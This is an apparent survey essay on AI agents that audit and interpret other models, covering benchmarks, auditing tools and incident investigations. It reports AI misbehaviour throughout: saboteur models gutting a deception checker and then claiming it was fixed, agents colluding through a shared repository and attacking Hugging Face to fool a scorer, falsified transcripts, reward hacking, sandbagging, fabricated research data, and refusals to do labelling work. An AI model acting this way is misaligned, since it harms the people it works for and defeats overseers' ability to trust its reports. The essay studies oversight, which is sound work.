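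How the team trained the target mattered more than the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained targets with supervised fine-tuning and in 22.2% on transcript-trained targets with KTO. That 29-point difference is larger than the best tool's 22.5-point improvement over chat alone. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. All these targets have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the differences in difficulty.

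Scaffolded text completion, the best tool, gets almost all of its advantage from the document-trained targets. It succeeded on 86.6% of runs when those targets had supervised fine-tuning and on 82.6% when they had KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the two transcript-trained groups. Chat alone scored 33.5% on the easier of those two groups. The tool probably does better on document-trained targets because models trained on documents about their own behaviour tend to reproduce them when asked to continue raw text. If a behaviour emerged during ordinary training, there might be no such documents to reproduce, so the 58.0% average may be a poor guide to how well the tool would work on a real case.

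### The extra compute in a scaffolded tool

When the agent calls a scaffolded tool, another copy of Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 inputs, following a hint if the agent provides one. The tool runs the target on all of them in parallel and returns every input with its output. Each output can be up to 128 tokens, so a call with 100 inputs can return up to 12,800 tokens from the target.

None of this counts towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. With the plain version of the tool, the agent has to write every input itself. If an input takes 50 tokens, 100 of them would use a fifth of its budget. Part of the gain from scaffolding therefore comes from parallel compute. None of it comes from a stronger model, since Haiku wrote the inputs too.

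But compute probably isn't the whole explanation. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it, and a larger budget would not help with a tool the agent doesn't use. To separate compute from other causes, researchers could give the agent a tool that runs 100 agent-written inputs at once, without counting the tokens against its budget. If this closed most of the gap to the scaffolded version, compute would be the main cause.

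Using compute this way also avoids a problem with pooling reports, where a super-agent has to choose among competing conclusions. With a scaffolded tool, one investigator gets a hundred pieces of evidence before reaching a conclusion.

### Evidence that agents failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They ran each tool on fixed inputs and asked a judge that knew the implanted behaviour whether the outputs gave strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

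One reason is that agents underuse good tools or use them badly. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some behaviours in document-trained targets, but agents with the plain tool succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have said anyway, which defeats the purpose of the tool.

Noisy tools can also distract the agent. With chat alone, the agent caught the target that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but with Petri's transcripts it did so in only 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the others, and half of these agents asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with the implanted behaviours. Steering towards honesty caused a similar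 problem, because steered targets often confessed to misalignment they did not have.

Petri did help with the target that defers to users even when they are wrong, where success rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41. An agent that took extra ideas from the transcripts but kept up its own questioning might have got this benefit without the loss.

Finally, an agent can see good evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. The agent saw SAE features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

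This part of the gap looks larger in the test without an agent because the judge in that test already knows the answer. A feature for programming formats is obviously relevant to someone who knows the target cheats on programming problems, but an investigator who doesn't know this may see it as one of many leads in a long list of features.

### Tools that leave the agent less to work out

Agents that struggle to interpret raw evidence should do better with a tool that returns something closer to the answer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a tool in *Introspection Adapters* by training a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known implanted behaviours. Adding these weights to a new model makes it describe its own behaviour. The standard AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool in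 the original set.

These figures predate a correction to AuditBench, so they aren't comparable with the 58.0% above. Sheshadri and colleagues found a bug in the KTO data that made some targets add an invented user message to their replies, so they retrained those targets and reran every experiment.

The adapters worked better on larger targets. In the Qwen3 family, models with an adapter correctly described 37.7% of new behaviours at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. This is a rare case of a larger target being easier to investigate, because the adapter uses the target's own ability. But the behaviours in this test resembled those the adapters had trained on, so the trend may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

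The adapters also tend to report behaviours that don't exist when they are used on models without the behaviours in their training set. AuditBench hardly penalises this, because every target has a hidden behaviour and the agent can make ten guesses. These false reports would matter much more to an auditor who had to decide whether a model had any hidden behaviour at all.

Two other studies changed the targets to make them easier to audit. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained fresh copies of Llama 70B on AuditBench targets' answers to ordinary questions. The copies learned about the hidden behaviour more readily than they learned to conceal it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read three answers from each model to questions about its hidden behaviour, and identified at least the topic in 78% of trials for the copies and 38%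 for the originals. These figures come from the easiest group, document-trained targets with supervised fine-tuning. Copies of KTO-trained targets revealed much less. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead fine-tunes 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour, which makes the behaviour more prominent in models that already have it. The auditor must already suspect a behaviour, so the method helps less with finding the right hypothesis.

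### A small model with 26 million activations

A tool can also do well with a weak underlying model. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built HARP, an agent that runs on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Its main tool is a searchable store of 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, each saved with the text around the token that produced it.

HARP receives an activation vector without the text it came from and has to work out what it represents. It first subtracts the average activation and then searches for the stored activations most similar to the result, a. If many of their texts are about music, it forms a direction for that concept:

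u = (v̄₊ − v̄₋) / ‖v̄₊ − v̄₋‖,

where v̄₊ is the average of the activations for the music texts and v̄₋ is the average for contrasting ones, or zero if there are none. It then removes this direction from the original vector:

a′ = a − (u · a)u.

HARP searches again with a′. If texts about music no longer appear, it accepts the concept and looks for another. If they still do, it tries a better direction or removes several directions at once.

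Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an activation oracle and with an SAE paired with another small language model that read its feature labels. In one test, each method had to distinguish texts that expressed a given concept from texts on related subjects that didn't express it. In another, each had to recover a secret word from a model trained to give hints about the word but never write it. A third test concerned models that silently assume the user is male or female.

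| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept or near miss (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The oracle and the SAE both needed training, while HARP needed only the store of activations and instructions for each task. But the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o mini investigates. On the secret-word test, HARP makes a single search and names the theme of the texts it finds. On the other tasks, it mostly follows written instructions in which much of the plan is already set out, as it is in HyVE's fixed stages. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP only with GPT-4o mini. A stronger model would have little room to show its skill with a single search, though it might help more on the open-ended task of listing the concepts in a vector, where HARP can take up to 25 steps.

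The contents of the store can matter more than the model. The store at first held few legal documents, so HARP couldn't find the subjects of summaries of bills from the US Congress. Adding a small set of legal documents solved the problem. A stronger model with the original store would still have had nothing suitable to retrieve. But the researchers added the documents after seeing HARP fail on this task, so its final score is probably higher than it would be in a new field.

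HARP's tools also limit what an agent can find, however strong its underlying model is. The agent can use them to find concepts that correspond to one or a few directions in a single layer, but it would need more tools to trace a computation that runs through several layers.

### Whether stronger agents would close the gap

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents become more capable, but their experiments used only Haiku 4.5. Shenoy and colleagues kept the standard agent, and Prasanna and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 only to read a few answers, so neither study tests the suggestion either. It is plausible for all three causes of the gap, since a stronger agent might use text completion without being told to, ignore Petri's irrelevant leads, or realise that rising enthusiasm is itself the hidden behaviour.

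A direct test would run a weaker and a stronger agent on the same targets, with both plain and scaffolded text completion. Scaffolding adds about 23 points for Haiku. If it added less for a stronger agent, the suggestion would be right, provided that Haiku still wrote the scaffolded inputs for both. The easy targets could mislead, because Haiku already succeeds in 86.6% of runs on one group with scaffolded text completion. A stronger agent could gain at most 13 points there, so the gap could narrow just because the scaffolded score was already near its maximum. The transcript-trained targets would be better for detecting improvement.

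The nearest thing to a published comparison comes from Petri. Anthropic used GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as auditors. Each ran the same 111 seed instructions on 14 target models, and all five judged every transcript. No auditor was clearly the best, though GPT-5 seemed better than the others at auditing Sonnet models. With an earlier system prompt, o4-mini had drawn out much more misaligned behaviour than the other auditors, so the ranking depended on the prompt.

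Some of the differences had little to do with auditing skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Changes to the prompt and a limit of one tool call per turn reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. In a small trial, Sonnet 4 took two to three times as long when allowed to think at length before acting, and its results did not improve.

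This comparison is weak evidence that underlying models don't matter. All five were strong models from roughly the same period, so they differed little in ability. The targets had no known hidden behaviour to find. The score measured how misaligned they appeared, so an auditor could raise it by pushing a target into bad behaviour, as early versions of Petri sometimes did. The seeds also specified what to look for, so the auditor mostly didn't have to form a hypothesis, which is where the AuditBench agents often failed. Anthropic itself says that the auditor's ability limits what Petri can do. For example, an auditor may be unable to simulate the output of complicated software convincingly, although a tool for running code would help.

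*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) ran Petri's second version with models on local hardware and measured what made the scores vary. On a general measure of concerning behaviour, differences between targets accounted for most of the variation, and the auditor and judge accounted for little. But the study compared safety-trained models with versions whose refusals had been removed, a difference that even a mediocre auditor should detect.

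The auditor's instructions and surroundings can also change the results, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found for the context that Petri's auditor receives. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a harmful request in 4 transcripts from ordinary audits and 19 from more realistic audits with the same seeds. In the ordinary audits, the auditor asked bluntly, and Sonnet kept refusing. In the realistic ones, the auditor hid the harmful part in routine work or built up to it gradually.

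Goodfire found that its research agents were too optimistic about their own results. Some made up data when a bug blocked the real experiment. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 as a meaningful signal, or accepted 100% accuracy as a breakthrough when it came from an error. The company expects many of these habits to disappear as the underlying models improve. It also thinks agents lack the judgement that researchers build up through experience, such as knowing when to accept a negative result and when to keep trying.

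Some of these habits persist in newer models. Claude Opus 5, which is much newer than the Claude Sonnet 4 in Goodfire's examples, submitted a feature for Portuguese on SAEScientist-Bench even though its own test had shown that the feature was more active on English.

In the meantime, Goodfire has a second agent criticise the first one's work, either afterwards or while the experiment is running. In one case, GPT-5 read a transcript of Sonnet 4's work and found an error in its experiment code. The agent's lack of memory is harder to fix this way, because much of what a new experiment depends on is in old conversations and abandoned ideas that the agent never sees. Goodfire found that even a well-written file of instructions can't replace the understanding a colleague builds up over a project.

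## Agents investigating frontier models

The largest open target in the controlled studies described so far was AuditBench's Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024, and most of the studies used far smaller ones. But the investigators have often been among the best models available.

| Study | Underlying models | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| SAEScientist-Bench | Ten, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
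| AgenticInterpBench | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 84 small synthetic transformers |
| Replication of published circuits | Claude Opus 4.1 | Four models, from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B |
| Anthropic's auditing game, 2026 version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| AuditBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |

There are practical reasons for this. White-box tools need the target's weights, which companies rarely release for their best models. Researchers who want to know the right answer in advance also usually have to train the target themselves.

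Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes a demonstration from November 2026 with an even larger mismatch. Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of networks thousands of times smaller than itself. Astra worked out from the weights alone that one network played the video game Pong. It also fixed a known bug in a language model by editing its weights, which raised the model's score on a maths test sixfold. Barez, who wasn't involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments of the same kind by people.

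All these studies pair a capable investigator with a fairly easy target, which means a high a and a low t in p(a, t). To find out whether investigators keep pace with harder targets, researchers would have to raise both together and count successes. No published study of interpretability agents appears to have done this. Bills and colleagues scaled investigators and targets only separately, Anthropic's comparison of Petri auditors used targets with no known answer, and Engels and colleagues studied games rather than interpretability.

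The remaining evidence comes from a few investigations of models at or near the frontier. These investigations are more realistic than the benchmarks but much less controlled.

### Three saboteurs among five Claude models

Anthropic audits its models for signs of misalignment before releasing them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested whether a lighter version of this audit would catch a model trying to sabotage the company.

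The targets were five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was then about four months old. All five had extra training on internal Anthropic knowledge so that they would recognise the company's work. Three were saboteurs. The team instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic, then trained these three on its replies without the instructions. One saboteur learned from replies that did as much damage as possible, and the other two from replies meant to be subtle. One of those two also trained on documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it violate safety rules. The team didn't train any of them to hide what they were doing from auditors.

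The auditors were Anthropic's internal version of Petri and Sam Bowman, a human researcher who does the same job in real audits. Treutlein and colleagues don't name the model Petri used, so we can't compare its ability with the targets'.

Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one blatant case, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checks the outputs of AI models for signs of deception. It rewrote the detection functions to return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the program.

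Without Bowman, the agent identified only one of the three models, the one that had learned to do as much damage as possible. Petri had already found the evidence against the other two, since its summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But the agent left these cases out of its overall report, and they barely changed the average scores.

An average can easily hide a few transcripts that contain sabotage. Suppose a model's 1,000 transcripts would average 2 on a ten-point scale for misalignment, but ten of them contain sabotage and score 9 instead of 2. The average rises by only 10 × 7 / 1,000 = 0.07, which is too small to notice. Sorting the transcripts by score would reveal the sabotage immediately. Bowman did roughly this when he found many of the incriminating transcripts by reading those that scored highest for bizarre behaviour.

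The agent's result also depended on the benign models used for comparison, which were more erratic than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5. If the team had compared the three saboteurs with the released version, average scores would have been enough to identify all of them. A stronger model might write a better overall report, but a scaffold that always forwarded the ten most suspicious transcripts could also fix much of the problem.

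A less obvious saboteur would be much harder to catch, because it might do only slightly worse work on Anthropic's projects and make every failure look like an honest mistake. No single transcript would prove anything, so an auditor would have to compare success rates over many tasks. If an honest model succeeded on 80% of tasks and a saboteur on 75%, the auditor would need about 560 tasks per model for the gap to reach two standard errors. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents carry out this kind of investigation well with their current tools.

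Some of Petri's techniques may also have worked only because of how the team trained the targets. For example, prefilling got the targets to admit their intentions. But Bowman also found that all three models openly committed sabotage, so his conclusion probably didn't depend on those admissions.

### Thirteen hundred transcripts in six days

The saboteurs were artificial, but in July 2026 a real incident produced far more evidence than people could read. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found that they could exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked and how to fool it.

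*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct these events. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

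The three investigators could not read all this themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large trees of further agents. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, and the other 5% ran on Sol. Unlike in the benchmarks, the investigating agents and the agents they studied ran on models from the same company and about the same time.

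This was transcript analysis, not a study of the models' internals. The analysis agents had no white-box tools, and the team couldn't query the unreleased model. They could form hypotheses about why an agent had joined the attack, but they couldn't change its instructions and run it again, which an interpretability agent would normally do.

METR (2026) estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript ignoring the message board. METR says it received the credits for free and took no payment for the work.

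Reading speed was probably not the main limit. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised the team's allowance from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 3 million, the whole set came to about 4 billion tokens, and the agents could have read it once in about ten minutes at the higher rate.

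Knowing what to believe was harder. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, which were often hard for the investigators to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. Some errors went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators expect others remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. They also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made that agent's reasoning look more innocent, or its achievements more impressive, than they were.

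The investigators also couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the incident and cooperated with agents they were supposed to have no contact with. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but they aren't confident they would have spotted any.

Adjusting the prompts improved the results somewhat. Some questions were easier to check than others. To test whether they had transcripts for most of the agents involved, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. There is no such test for a question like "why did this agent join?", and checking the answer may require reading a lot of surrounding context.

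Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, for instance by making it appear that they had run a different command. The falsified parts that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and in the reasoning the investigators saw, the agents were always trying to fool the benchmark's scorer, not human investigators. But an agent that can edit its own records might tamper with an experiment, which a frozen network can't do. If future targets do this better, they will be harder to investigate even if their internals are no more complicated.

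Petri and the Sol agents could both find relevant evidence, but neither reliably highlighted the most important parts for readers. Anthropic's 2025 auditing agent similarly buried the correct root cause in a report that listed 139 behaviours. This weakness seriously limits large investigations, because people can read only a small part of what the agents produce. Researchers may find it easier to work on than interpreting a frontier model's internals, since they can practise on any large collection of transcripts in which people have already marked the important events.

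### Five auditors on the same transcripts

The METR investigation used only Sol for its analysis, so it can't show whether a different model would have done better. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson followed up on the doubts raised in the METR investigation and compared several models on transcripts that people had already labelled.

The transcripts came from MALT, a METR collection of logs from frontier models working through METR's test tasks. The kinds of misbehaviour that mattered most were reward hacking, in which the agent cheats on the task, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. METR created most of MALT's sandbagging cases artificially, by telling a model to underperform and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning.

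METR had tested GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano as auditors. Hall and Thompson retested both and added three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

Some cases were too easy to reveal differences between the models. In one, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that measured its performance so that it would always pass, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would believe every submission was correct. All the auditors recognised this as cheating.

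Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common misbehaviour is. For sandbagging, the auditor catches 80% of real cases (τ = 0.8) and flags 5% of innocent transcripts (f = 0.05). If one transcript in five contains sandbagging, 80% of the flags are correct. If only one in a hundred does, 1,000 transcripts yield 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so someone has to read about 58 transcripts to find 8 cases, and the auditor still misses 2. Catching those 2 would mean lowering the threshold and reading many more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't good enough for uses that require catching almost every case.

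They are much more useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, because the errors can be subtracted. If the auditor flags a share F of all transcripts, then the share that really contain the behaviour is

π = (F − f) / (τ − f).

With the same rates, if an auditor flags 8% of transcripts, we can estimate that about 4% contain sandbagging. This estimate is valid only if τ and f are the same for the new transcripts as for the labelled ones. An auditor tested on last year's agents might catch a smaller share of the sandbagging by this year's agents, and the formula would then underestimate the problem while it was getting worse.

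The main limit of this comparison for our purposes is that it tests older and newer auditors only on old targets. METR had people label the transcripts in October 2025, so even GPT-6 Astra was reading the work of agents at least a year old. MALT contains logs from several models, so researchers could use it to compare older and newer targets. Adding labelled transcripts from 2026 would extend that comparison to current targets.

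Two other new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, produced no results because they refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would stay comparable. A newer model can therefore be a worse investigator for reasons unrelated to its ability. Refusals could also be easy to miss in a large automated audit if the scaffold counted them as transcripts with nothing to report.

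### Why weaker models might be able to read stronger ones

None of these cases involved reading a frontier model's activations. Predictions about whether agents will be able to do this as models improve still rest mostly on argument.

Optimists can point to how quickly the investigators are improving. In the 2023 study of artificial functions, GPT-4 failed to describe nearly half of them, including some that were single lines of arithmetic. By November 2026, Astra could repair a small language model by editing its weights. If a model can soon do the same for a language model a thousand times larger, the present mismatch will seem temporary.

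A second argument is that the investigator may not need to be as capable as its target. *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (tsogt, 2026) bases this on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. The post uses the example of a party game in which a player has to convey a secret word using only words from a list of 33. The partner can often guess it, presumably because both players already know what chocolate or salt is. Similarly, a weaker model might understand a stronger one's activations if both have learned the same concepts and something translates between the two models.

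Li and colleagues' work gives this some support. A better projection between two models recovered much of what the explainer had been missing, although the target still explained itself best. But the argument works only for concepts that the weaker model has. If a frontier model plans an attack using an idea that the investigator has never learned, a translation may produce the nearest familiar idea, and a plausible wrong answer could be worse than none. An investigator that shares the target's concepts also may not know how the target combines them. An agent could partly make up for these gaps by running experiments, because it can observe an idea's effects without first understanding the idea.

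The third argument is that large models may be easier to understand than people thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks have an understandable function, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata had previously worked on the 2023 OpenAI study in which most explanations of GPT-2's neurons were poor.

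For years, many researchers explained confusing neurons by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for several unrelated concepts. Cammarata instead blames ordinary faults in early networks, made worse by weak tools. The evidence includes InceptionV1, an old image model. Almost no neurons in its last layer made sense, but after standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret.

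For language models the evidence is more preliminary. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. The review calls the work good but says the excitement is overdone, and it warns against reading the result as a like-for-like rise in interpretable neurons from 1.7% to 90%. Even so, if Cammarata is right, the sharp fall that Bills and colleagues saw with larger targets may have come from the particular networks and tools they used, and larger networks are not necessarily much harder to investigate.

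### Why targets might outrun their investigators

An agent that does well on small synthetic transformers could do worse on real models, as happened with an earlier interpretability method. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers found a feature for "God" in a toy model with 512 neurons and hoped that the same method would work on real models. By 2024 and 2025, features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. The supposed "God" feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. Teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results, and when they used these features for practical jobs such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did as well or better.

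Understanding each part of a network also doesn't explain how the parts work together. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in all. In Khan and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $0.91 per component. At that price, which is optimistic for a much larger model, investigating every head once would cost less than $5,000. But there are 13 million pairs of heads and 22 billion groups of three. Investigating every pair at the same price would cost about $12 million.

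Some effects appear only in such groups, as with the backup heads in Llama-3-8B's addition circuit. An agent doesn't have to try every combination, because a good hypothesis can narrow millions of candidates to a handful. A stronger underlying model might help most with this search, but HyVE's agents didn't have to do it, because Khan and colleagues told them which components to study.

Frontier models also do things that smaller ones can't, and an investigator has to identify these behaviors before it can explain them. For example, a frontier model might pretend to be aligned, which isn't a concern with a two-layer model.

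### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced the team's new priorities and said that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. It doesn't yet think the translation tools are reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

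Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Anthropic increasingly has to investigate incidents, including its models attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Another reason is a more general worry that people will learn less from models' outputs and written reasoning as the models become more capable.

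The natural language autoencoder, the activation-to-text tool that helped agents in Anthropic's auditing game, shows how this kind of translation can work on a frontier target. It consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a text description, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the difference between

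h and R(V(h)).

If the description leaves out something important, R can't rebuild h accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such pairs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed its audit findings with independent methods.

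This design could help investigators keep pace with stronger models because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, so a more capable target comes with a more capable verbaliser. An investigator that is good at reading text could then work with descriptions of activations that it would struggle to interpret as raw numbers. This is close to what tsogt hopes for, but it doesn't require the two models to share the same representations.

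However, the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not descriptions that are true or easy to understand. The verbaliser could choose words that carry information R can use but a human or agent would miss. It could also describe something false that happens to help R. An agent can guard against this by changing the prompt or steering the target, then checking whether the behaviour changes as it should if the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this kind of checking themselves on Opus 4.6, while the agents in the auditing game used the tool on Haiku 3.5, a much older and smaller model.
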